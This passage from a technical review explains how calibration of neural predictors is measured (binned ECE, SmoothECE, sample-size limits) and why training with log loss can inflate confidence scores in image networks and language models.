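When scores do vary, the result depends on the bins. A common choice is ten bins of equal width. The top bin then combines scores of 0.9, which imply one error in ten guesses, with scores of 0.999, which imply one in 1,000, while several lower bins may be nearly empty. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that recent large models produce this pattern.

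Opposite errors can cancel inside the crowded bin. Suppose it holds 4,500 guesses scored 0.92, of which 98% are right, and 4,500 scored 0.99, of which 93% are right. The average score and the share of right guesses are both 0.955, so the bin has no gap, even though every score in it is off by 0.06 and the higher-scored guesses are right less often.

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues define a variant of ECE in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* that compares each guess's score with the accuracy of its bin, instead of averaging the scores first. It is never lower than the usual ECE. In this example it is 0.035, so we can at least tell that something is wrong.

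With unlimited data, binning can make the calibration error look smaller but never larger. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves this with the triangle inequality, which says that the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. With limited data, chance pushes the estimate up, because the share of correct predictions in a bin almost never equals the true rate exactly, and the ECE counts deviations in both directions as error.

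Predictor A is perfectly calibrated, and its ECE is zero because the table lists the exact expected counts. In a real sample of 10,000 guesses, the counts would differ a little, and the measured ECE would average about 0.005. In a sample of 100 guesses, it would average about 0.05. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the bias of the binned ECE is most severe for perfectly calibrated models. This bias could lead someone to choose the wrong correction for a network's scores.

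More bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer guesses in each. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* gives a formula for the trade-off. For n guesses, N bins and a calibration error ε that is small, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is roughly

n · ε² / √(2N)

Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal a calibration error, using four times as many bins requires twice as many guesses for the same chance of detecting it. Detecting an error half as large requires four times as many guesses.

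No binning scheme avoids the problem entirely. Scores are continuous, so a given score may occur only once in a test, and one guess is not enough to estimate how often guesses with that score are right. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no estimate is guaranteed to approach the true calibration error, however large the sample. One such assumption is that guesses scored 0.981 and 0.982 are about equally reliable.

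A common remedy for skewed scores is to give every bin the same number of guesses, which makes the bins narrow where scores are dense. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found equal-count bins more accurate than equal-width ones for every binned measure it tested. It also proposes using as many bins as possible without the share of correct guesses falling from any bin to the next. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared how different measures ranked several correction methods on an image network. The rankings agreed much better among measures with equal-count bins than among measures with equal-width bins.

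Equal-count bins lose detail where scores are sparse. With ten such bins, predictor B's 1,000 guesses at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 all fall into the lowest bin. That bin's average score is 0.66 and its share right is 0.53, so the diagram does not show that the guesses at 0.40 are calibrated and those at 0.80 are far too confident. The other nine bins all contain guesses at 0.99, divided among them by chance. The same happens in practice if software rounds most scores to 1.00.

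Nearly empty bins most distort the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves this measure out for that reason. Ma and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether its own answers to 300 SVAMP problems were true and used the probability of "True" as a confidence score. The ECE was 0.058, but the maximum calibration error was 0.999. Since 94% of the answers were right, the gap must come from a bin of answers that scored almost zero and were all right. Given the low ECE, that bin held at most 17 answers and may have held only one. When the researchers recalculated the maximum calibration error on random resamples of the problems, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.999.

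### Smoothing instead of binning

The ECE can also depend heavily on where the bin boundaries lie. Suppose a predictor gives every guess 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Then suppose the score of each right guess rises to 0.801 and that of each wrong guess falls to 0.799. If a bin boundary lies at 0.8, it separates the right guesses from the wrong ones, and the ECE rises to 0.32. If the nearest boundaries are at 0.75 and 0.85, the ECE rises to only 0.0006.

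Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. At each point t on the score axis, they average the difference between outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and score over all guesses. A bell-shaped weight K gives guesses with scores close to t the most influence:

smoothed gap at t = Σ K(t, score) · (outcome − score) / Σ K(t, score)

SmoothECE is the average size of this gap, ignoring its sign, with more weight where scores are dense. For scores close to one, the bell curve would extend past the end of the scale, so the method folds the excess back inside. This matters a great deal when most scores are close to one.

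The width of the bell curve serves the same purpose as the bin width, and widening it can only lower the result. An algorithm, not the user, sets the width in proportion to the calibration error that the method reports. In an example by Błasiok and Nakkiran, the same data have an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a SmoothECE of 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a fixed width of 0.05 for its curves, which blends guesses at 0.95 confidence with guesses at 0.99.

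None of predictor B's scores is too low, so smoothing doesn't cancel out any of its errors, and its SmoothECE is also 0.145. Smoothing also doesn't help detect scores that have collapsed onto the average accuracy. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of algorithms for analysing pulse signals, notes that a model can get a good SmoothECE by always predicting the frequency of the most probable class.

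### How many guesses a check needs

A bin without errors may seem to confirm a score of 0.99 or 0.999, but it only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent guesses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is

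p ≈ 3/n

A run of 100 right guesses is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as 3%. It takes 300 right guesses in a row to bring this upper limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. A convincing check of a score of 0.999 needs considerably more data than that, because a calibrated predictor would make about three errors in 3,000 such guesses, and those errors would raise the upper limit.

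Large calibration errors are much easier to find. Among 100 guesses that predictor B scores at 0.99, we would expect about 16 to be wrong, instead of the one that a calibrated predictor would get wrong. A few hundred guesses with known outcomes are plenty to distinguish B from A, but too few to distinguish an accuracy of 0.99 from 0.999.

Testing whether low scores are accurate takes a large sample because they are rare. If only 2% of guesses score below 0.5, a test needs about 5,000 guesses to include 100 low-scoring ones. A study can therefore measure the overall expected calibration error (ECE) precisely and still have almost no information on whether the predictor's low scores are accurate.

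The formula assumes that guesses are independent, but security events often depend on one another. In one test, Shen and colleagues had Tiresias predict each successive event on 200 machines, which produced 32,391 guesses, or about 160 per machine. If one machine keeps receiving the same attack, 160 correct guesses may be little better evidence than a few. Resampling whole machines instead of single guesses would give a more realistic margin of error.

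### Rare kinds of event

A predictor can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for rare events. Suppose it makes 9,900 guesses of common events at 0.99 confidence, of which 99% are right, and 100 guesses of a rare exploit, also at 0.99, of which only half are right. The ECE over all the guesses is 0.005, but the gap between confidence and accuracy for the exploit alone is 0.49. Shen and colleagues expect Tiresias to have trouble with rare intrusion attempts because the training data contain few examples, but they do not report scores or precision by event type.

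*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) includes a class-wise calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins separately for each class and averages the gaps. With 4,495 kinds of event, this average could hide the problem again. Most events have a probability near zero at almost every step and almost never happen, so they would add thousands of tiny gaps to the average. It makes more sense to check the most important events separately. The 3/n limit is then severe, since even 30 predictions of an exploit with no errors still allow an error rate of about 10%.

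The groups used to check calibration must be based on what the predictor guessed, not on what happened. In a situation where a harmless alert follows 99% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, a calibrated predictor always guesses the harmless alert with a score of 0.99. If an analyst selects only the cases in which the exploit occurred, every guess is wrong and has a score of 0.99. This looks like extreme overconfidence, but a calibrated score of 0.99 means that about one guess in 100 will be wrong, and the analyst has selected only those wrong guesses.

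## Why do neural predictors so rarely give their best guess a low probability?

High scores are sometimes accurate, because even a perfect predictor seldom gives its best guess a probability below 0.5 when the next event is usually easy to predict or the doubt is mostly between two events. Other causes inflate the scores. The network may have too few examples of a situation to estimate the probabilities well, and log loss keeps pushing scores towards one even after the network gets all its training examples right. Several causes can act on the same predictor, and a histogram of its scores alone is not enough to tell them apart.

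### Honest reasons for high scores

A best guess between two options always scores at least 0.5, so a lower score requires at least three plausible next events. A predictor of security events may have thousands of events to choose from, but if an attack script always continues with either a directory traversal or a file download, the accurate score for the best guess is at least 0.5, however unpredictable the choice between them is.

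Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, gives a more general limit. In bits, it is

H = Σ p(k) · log₂(1/p(k))

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, one bit for a fair coin toss, and three bits for a choice among eight equally likely events. For the earlier four-event example, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it is 0.62 bits. Suppose the best guess has a probability m below 0.5, so that log₂(1/m) is more than 1. No event is more likely than the best guess, so log₂(1/p(k)) is at least log₂(1/m) for every event k. The entropy is a weighted average of these terms, so it is also more than one bit.

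A best guess with a probability below 0.5 means the prediction has more than one bit of entropy, so the share of such guesses cannot exceed the average entropy in bits. If the average is 0.2 bits, at most 20% of guesses can score below 0.5, because 20% of predictions at one bit each would already account for the whole average. Scores below 0.25 require more than two bits, so at most 10% of guesses can be that low.

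The true entropy of a stream of real events is unknown, but a network's log loss on new data gives an upper limit, because the true probabilities give the lowest average log loss, and that lowest value is their entropy. Suppose the log loss on a large test set is 0.14 nats, which is 0.20 bits (0.14 divided by 0.693). A situation in which every possible event has a true probability below 0.5 has more than 1 bit of entropy, so at most about 20% of the situations can be of this kind. This holds even if the network's own scores are badly calibrated.

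Automated attacks produce streams with low entropy. Suppose a scanner sends 20 probes in a fixed order and then tries one of eight exploits at random. Of the 20 predictions after the first probe, 19 are certain and one has an entropy of three bits, so the average is 0.15 bits. A perfect predictor gives its best guess a probability of 1.0 in 95% of cases and 0.125 in the other 5%, and it is right about 96% of the time.

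A predictor that uses more past events can also give higher scores and still be calibrated. Suppose event X follows event A half the time, but always when B came before A and never when C did. A predictor that uses only the last event gives X a probability of 0.5, and one that uses the last two gives it 1 or 0. Both are calibrated. On average, extra context never raises the true entropy of the next event. Tiresias made fewer than half as many errors as a Markov chain, so its scores could be much higher than the chain's and still be calibrated.

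The error rate also limits how many low scores a calibrated predictor can give. In such a predictor, the average of 1 − score equals the error rate. Each guess scored below 0.5 adds more than 0.5 to the sum, so the share of these guesses must be less than twice the error rate. That is under 34% if 17% of guesses are wrong, and under 14% if 7% are wrong. Tiresias had both error rates, on different test dates. Both limits are far above the negligible number of low scores that Shen and colleagues reported. For the Tiresias scores to be calibrated, most of the uncertainty would have to be between two events, or in situations where one event is clearly the most likely.

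### Frequencies copied from a few cases

Suppose a history occurs n times in the training data, and event k follows it n(k) times. The log loss from these cases is

−Σ n(k) · ln p(k)

and it is lowest when p(k) = n(k)/n. A network flexible enough to treat every history separately would minimize its training loss by copying these frequencies. The copies are accurate for a history with thousands of cases, but a long history may occur only once or twice.

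Take an event that truly follows a certain history 70% of the time, with one alternative that follows the other 30%. After a single past case, the copied frequency is 1.0 for whichever event happened. With probability 0.7 the guess is the common event, which is right 70% of the time. With probability 0.3 it is the rare event, which is right 30% of the time. The score is always 1.0, but the share of right guesses is only

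0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three past cases, there are four possibilities:

| Times the common event followed | Probability | Guess | Score | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | common event | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.441 | common event | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.189 | rare event | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.027 | rare event | 1.00 | 0.3 |

The score is 1.00 with probability 0.37 and 0.67 with probability 0.63, so it averages 0.79. The guess is the common event with probability 0.784, so the share of right guesses is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61. Guesses scored 1.00 are right 67% of the time, and those scored 0.67 are right 58% of the time. The gap between the average score and the share of right guesses shrinks as the number of cases grows. With nine cases, the average score is 0.72 and 66% of guesses are right. With 25 cases, the figures are 0.70 and 69%.

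The bias comes from taking the larger of the two estimated frequencies as the score. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so over many samples of three cases, the estimate for the common event averages exactly 0.7. But when the rare event happens to appear more often in a sample, the predictor guesses the rare event and uses its inflated frequency as the score. This raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.79. It also lowers the share of right guesses from 0.70 to 0.61, because the rare event is usually the wrong choice. The two effects contribute about equally to the 18-point gap between the average score and the share of right guesses.

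More alternatives make the bias worse. If ten events are equally likely, the best possible guess is right 10% of the time. A predictor that copies the frequencies from three cases gives its best guess an average score of 0.43, and one that copies them from a single case always gives 1.0. The leading frequency is 1 after one case and at least 0.5 after two, so such a predictor cannot score below 0.5 until it has seen a history at least three times, however hard the next event is to predict.

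A neural network applies what it learns from one history to similar ones, so its estimates usually rest on more cases than the exact history provides. But estimates that pool all the data are still noisy. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) showed this for logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability for one of two outcomes. The fitted model was overconfident at every score between 0.5 and 1, even with data that really came from such a model and many more examples, n, than weights. When n and d are both large, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n. In one simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights, the model was overconfident at all levels.

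The fitted weights always differ a little from the true ones, so examples with the same fitted logit have a range of true logits, which tend to be closer to zero than the fitted one. Suppose the fitted logit is 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90, and the true logits of these examples average 1.85 and mostly lie within 0.3 of that. About 86% of the guesses will then be right.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on large weights. Bai and colleagues note that such a penalty generally reduces the error. They also constructed a different function for converting sums to probabilities, which makes the fitted model underconfident at some scores. Noisy estimates therefore often lead to overconfidence, but not always.

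### How log loss drives the logits apart

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the log loss. The direction of each step depends on how the loss changes with each logit. If event y happened, the gradient is

∂loss/∂z(k) = p(k) − 1 for k = y, and p(k) for every other event

In the four-event example, if the default-password login happens, the gradient is −0.10 for the login's logit and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the others. A training step moves each logit against its gradient, so the login's logit rises and the others fall. When the login's probability reaches 0.99, its gradient is a tenth as large. The gradient and the loss reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which would require an infinite gap between the logits.

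If the same history sometimes leads to a different event, training on those cases pushes the scores the other way, and they settle at the observed frequencies. A network that gets every training example right has no such cases, so it can always reduce its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than 1. This changes its scores but not its guesses, as the table shows for the four-event example.

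| Logits multiplied by | Score of the login | Log loss if the login happens | Log loss if the WordPress download happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 11.4 |

Larger logits always look better on training examples that the network already gets right, because only the third column matters there. Some guesses on new data are wrong, and the last column shows the penalty for larger logits in those cases.

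Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens in logistic regression. They assumed that the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. A simplified version with one training example gives the main idea. Let u be the logit in favour of the right answer. When u is large, the push on it is about e⁻ᵘ, so

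du/dt = e⁻ᵘ, which gives u ≈ ln t

after t steps, if we choose the units of time suitably. The score is then about 1 − 1/t, or 0.999 after 1,000 steps and 0.999999 after a million. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of t for any separable dataset, and that they settle on the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. They extended the result to more than two classes.

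The growth is slow but unlimited, and it also affects new examples. Suppose a new example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, 0.3 times as far from it as the nearest training examples. After t steps, its logit is about −0.3 ln t. The predictor gives its wrong guess a probability of 0.89 after 1,000 steps and 0.98 after a million.

The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed. Soudry and colleagues therefore also trained a convolutional image classifier, with no penalty on large weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

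| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training log loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation log loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The guesses on held-out images improved while their log loss more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use the error, not the loss, to decide when to stop training, since the rising loss merely reflects larger weights. That is good advice for someone who needs only the guesses, but larger weights are the problem for someone who uses the scores.

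Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues observed the same growth in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), which studied small networks that learned arithmetic, including a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. After the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, the updates mostly scaled up the logits, until the scores reached the limits of computer arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So once the leading logit is about 16 points ahead of the others, the computed probability is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and training stops pushing up the correct answer's logit.

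Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stops the growth much earlier. In the one-example version, adding λu²/2 to the loss makes u stop growing at a finite value, where the penalty balances the push from the original loss. The score settles at about 0.995 with λ = 0.001 and about 0.97 with λ = 0.01. The penalty needed to make scores match accuracy depends on how often the network is wrong on new data, which the training loss does not measure.

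*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that larger logits do not automatically worsen calibration. A rising score becomes too high only if accuracy does not rise with it. Where scores are already too high, raising them further widens the gap between score and accuracy unless more guesses become right.

### Experiments with image networks

Guo and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, ECE was 4.85% for the five-layer network mentioned earlier, 10.37% for a 40-layer network called DenseNet, and 16.53% for a 110-layer network called ResNet. A wide 32-layer ResNet had an average score of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. This 15-point gap equals its ECE, so its scores were too high in practically every bin.

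To look for causes, Guo and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time. They varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer and the width of a 14-layer ResNet. The ECE grew substantially with both, even where the larger networks made fewer errors. Batch normalization, which stabilizes training by rescaling the signals inside the network, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, even well past the setting that gave the highest accuracy. Developers who choose weight decay for accuracy will therefore tend to choose too little for calibration. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what caused the miscalibration, but their results fit the account of growing logits, since larger networks can fit their training data more easily and weight decay limits the size of the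 weights.

They also followed a 110-layer ResNet during training. After the 250th pass, when they reduced the training step size, the log loss on test images fell sharply and then began to rise. During that rise, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was getting better at choosing the right class while its probabilities got worse.

The amount of training data per class may matter as much as the design. The same 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10, which has as many training images as CIFAR-100 but a tenth as many classes. A related network trained on nearly 600,000 photographs of house numbers had an ECE of 0.44%. Both tasks are also easier than CIFAR-100, and overconfidence can produce only a small ECE when a predictor makes few errors. The house-number network was wrong on only 1.98% of its test images.

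In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes. After the 150th pass, the average log loss on test images rose markedly. It kept falling for the images that the network classified correctly, so the misclassified images caused the entire increase.

This split is partly expected in any network whose logits grow, since higher scores reduce the loss on right guesses and raise it on most wrong ones. A more informative result is that the entropy of the predicted distributions fell throughout training for both right and wrong guesses, so the network also became more certain of its mistakes. Late in training, when calibration worsened, the last layer's weights also grew larger than in networks trained with a modified loss that limits this growth.

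Stopping training earlier can improve calibration, but it can also increase errors. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the version of the network with the lowest ECE on validation images. This version also had a lower ECE on test images, but it made significantly more errors. Tiresias's developers also used validation data to choose a version. If they judged the versions by precision, their choice offered little protection against inflated scores, because precision can improve while calibration gets worse.

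### When log loss does produce calibrated scores

Many networks trained on log loss are well calibrated, so this training doesn't always inflate scores. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is nearly calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment to its scores would reduce its loss on new data by much. Such an adjustment replaces each score with another according to a smooth rule, for example by lowering all scores near 0.99 to about 0.84.

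For predictions with two outcomes and squared loss (the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1), they proved that

(calibration error)² ≤ largest possible reduction in loss ≤ 2 × calibration error

The calibration error here is a smooth version of the ECE. For example, the overconfident predictor B from the previous section has a squared loss of 0.165 when the outcome is whether its guess is right. Replacing each score with the actual share of right guesses lowers the loss by 0.022, to 0.143. B's calibration error is 0.145, so by the formula, the reduction must be between 0.021 and 0.29. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the link between low loss and calibration to predictions with many possible outcomes, which is the case that matters for sequence predictors.

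The condition is much weaker than predicting the true probabilities. A network can meet it while being far from the best possible predictor, as long as no simple adjustment would improve its predictions. Deep networks can plausibly meet it because an extra layer or two could make the adjustment, so training should already have found any easy improvement. Błasiok and colleagues describe this last step as an informal conjecture. Logistic regression often cannot make the adjustment itself. In one of their examples, two classes overlap only in the middle of a range. The true probability is 0.5 throughout the overlap, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its scores there are too far from 0.5.

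The condition must hold on new data, but training reduces the loss on the training examples. If a network has memorized a small dataset, its training loss is almost zero and no adjustment could reduce it much, yet lowering all its scores would greatly reduce its loss on new data. If the training set is so large that the network sees most examples only once, the two losses are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the image networks of 2017 were overconfident and many later ones were not.

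In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by training a small vision transformer to distinguish cars from trucks. In one version, it made 100 passes through the same 10,000 images. Early on, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though more than 20% of its guesses on test images were wrong. As it began to memorize the training images, its scores on test images rose above 0.9, too high for its accuracy. By the end, its ECE was close to zero on the training images and close to the error rate on test images, as happens when nearly every score is 1. When a network received fresh images on every pass, its ECE on test images stayed low throughout.

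Across several network designs, the difference in ECE between test and training images was never larger than the difference in error. As a rough rule, then, if a network makes 2% errors on its training data and 10% on new data, and its scores on the training data are calibrated, its ECE on new data should be at most about 8%. Carrell and colleagues present the rule as an observation that holds in many natural settings but has exceptions.

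The condition also covers the result of Bai and colleagues. Their logistic regression had far too few weights to memorize its data, but it still fitted some of the noise, and slightly smaller weights would have reduced its loss on new examples. The condition depends on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. A very large network that repeats its training data can have a large gap, but a modest shortage of data is enough to cause a small one.

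Theory from 2025 and 2026 supports this account, mostly for simple models. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) proved that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term for the difference between the two. They also derived conditions under which two-layer neural networks and two other kinds of model are both accurate and well calibrated.

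Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression with more weights than examples and outcomes that are partly random. The calibration error goes to zero as the number of examples grows if training stops at the right moment, but if training continues indefinitely, the error never disappears and the log loss on new data grows without limit. The right moment depends on the true probabilities, so the proof shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it. They also showed that stopping early and penalizing large weights lead to similar solutions, which helps explain why weight decay improved calibration in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) provides a calibration guarantee for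 training with such a penalty.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, found that the training method matters too. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with five methods, one of which, Muon, produced unusually large gaps between the logits on the training images. The ECE on those images fell almost to zero, but it remained high on test images. If the right answer's logit is ahead of all K − 1 others by at least m, the probability left for wrong answers is at most (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ. With ten classes and a lead of 10, that is 0.0004. The predictions on the training images are then nearly all correct and have scores close to 1, so the ECE is close to zero. When the network misclassifies a test image, a wrong answer has the largest logit, and a large gap gives that answer a high score. Morosini and colleagues also found that the ECE on training images rose in the middle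 of training before it fell, so it is not always as close to zero as the results of Carrell and colleagues suggest.

Evidence on whether larger image networks are worse calibrated is mixed. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that the newest, especially vision transformers and another design without convolutions, were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so the earlier finding that calibration worsens with size held only weakly.

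Minderer and colleagues also examined whether larger training sets explained the improvement. They compared ResNet-based models first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After a simple correction for average overconfidence, one version of the model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 with the three training sets, respectively. The number of images had no significant effect on calibration, whereas longer initial training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. The researchers suspect that the network's design is an important factor.

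This is evidence against the idea that large datasets alone produce calibrated scores, but it isn't decisive. The correction removes the overall inflation that memorization should cause, so the corrected figures provide little evidence about that effect. All versions also had a final round of training on the same 1.3 million images, which may have affected their scores more than the initial training did.

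Later models also weaken the case for design. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, gave scores that were too low on familiar kinds of images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which would put its average score at about 0.77. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the opposite of what the 2021 comparison would suggest.

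The newer models' underconfidence is compatible with the account of growing logits. These models had much more initial training and stronger techniques against overfitting, which can hold scores down too far. They also fail the condition of Błasiok and colleagues, because raising their scores would reduce their loss on new data. Neither the size of a network nor its use of log loss is enough to predict whether its scores will be too high, too low or about right. Repeated passes through a limited dataset with little weight decay are a stronger sign that scores will be too high. This kind of training is much less typical of language models, many of which see most of their training text only once.

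## How are token probabilities distributed in language models, and are they calibrated?

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it computes a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. A long answer therefore comes with hundreds or thousands of confidence scores, most of them close to one. Base models are often well calibrated if one groups answers by meaning rather than wording. Post-training tends to push the scores too high, and in some models it leaves almost no variation between them.

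### Most tokens are nearly certain

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, write out its reasoning on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. They computed the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for 20%.

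If the entropy is below 0.01 nats, the most probable token has a probability of at least 0.998. If the most probable token has a probability below 0.5, the entropy must be above 0.693 nats (one bit), which is slightly higher than the other threshold, 0.672 nats. Fewer than 20% of the most probable tokens can therefore have had a probability below 0.5. The true share may be much smaller, because entropy is also high when one token has a probability of 0.8 and hundreds of others share the rest.

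Guan, Li and colleagues found a similarly shaped distribution in 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models (*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, 2026). The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

In the Qwen3-8B texts, the least uncertain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The most uncertain were words that set the direction of the next step, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". To test whether this uncertainty mattered, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A lower temperature makes the leading token more likely. Lowering it only at the uncertain tokens hurt the model's contest results much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at the nearly certain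 tokens could turn the output into nonsense. Many of the high scores therefore seem justified, as when the first half of a long word leaves little doubt about the second.

Entropy describes only the model's own distribution, so these figures do not measure calibration. Calibration can be tested on human-written text, where the model's predictions can be compared with the actual next token; there is no such token when the model writes its own text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* cites strong evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are usually calibrated on human-written text. But token probabilities do not translate directly into the probability that an answer is right, which is what someone asking a question wants to know.

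### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.90. Müller and colleagues measured average response lengths of 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and 2,403 tokens on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). At those lengths, the probability drops to 0.06 and about 3 in 100 billion, respectively.

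The product of the token probabilities is far smaller for real reasoning texts. In the Qwen3-8B data, 20% of tokens had more than 0.672 nats of entropy, so the average over all tokens was at least 0.134 nats. A sampled text of 1,000 such tokens therefore typically has a probability below e⁻¹³⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁸, even though most of its tokens have high probabilities.

Multiplying the token probabilities of a long answer gives a tiny number, which is the correct probability of that exact wording but useless as a confidence score, because a right answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Müller and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability, a method meant to ignore differences in wording at each token before multiplying. Its scores for long answers were still near zero, whether the answers were right or wrong.

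A common way to correct for length is to take the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities, which is their geometric mean. If every token has probability 0.99, the score is 0.99 at any length. But this score is no longer the probability of any event, so training on log loss does not push it towards the share of answers that are right.

### Grouping answers by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a confidence score that refers to an event, namely that the model's most common answer is correct. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" count as the same answer. They used text matching to group most of the mathematics responses and another language model for the rest. The score is the share of responses in the largest group.

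The paper also explains why predicting tokens should make these scores calibrated. It builds on the earlier result that a predictor is calibrated when no simple adjustment to its scores would reduce its loss. Suppose a model's leading answers with a share of 0.7 are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the share to 0.6 on all such questions would reduce the log loss, but a language model can do this only by changing its token probabilities.

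Suppose 70% of a model's responses to a question are Canberra and 30% are Sydney. To change these shares to 60% and 40%, the model would have to multiply the probability of starting with "Canberra" by 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and of starting with "Sydney" by 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. If responses starting with "It's" lead to Canberra in 70% of cases, the probability of "It's" should stay the same, and the model has to make the adjustment at the next token. The model therefore needs to estimate at every step how likely it is to end up with each answer.

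*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that the link between calibration and loss also holds for grouped answers, and that a model with the necessary estimates needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. The rest of the argument depends on Błasiok and colleagues' informal conjecture that training makes every easy improvement.

The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. It does not predict this for models that reason first, because they often cannot estimate their final answer before working it out. Nor does it predict this for models later trained with a loss other than log loss.

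More than 650 experiments tested these predictions, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, contains questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A calibrated model that gets most of these questions wrong must have a low average score, so low scores are not rare in every language model.

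Base models that reasoned step by step through math problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well below 100% of the responses.

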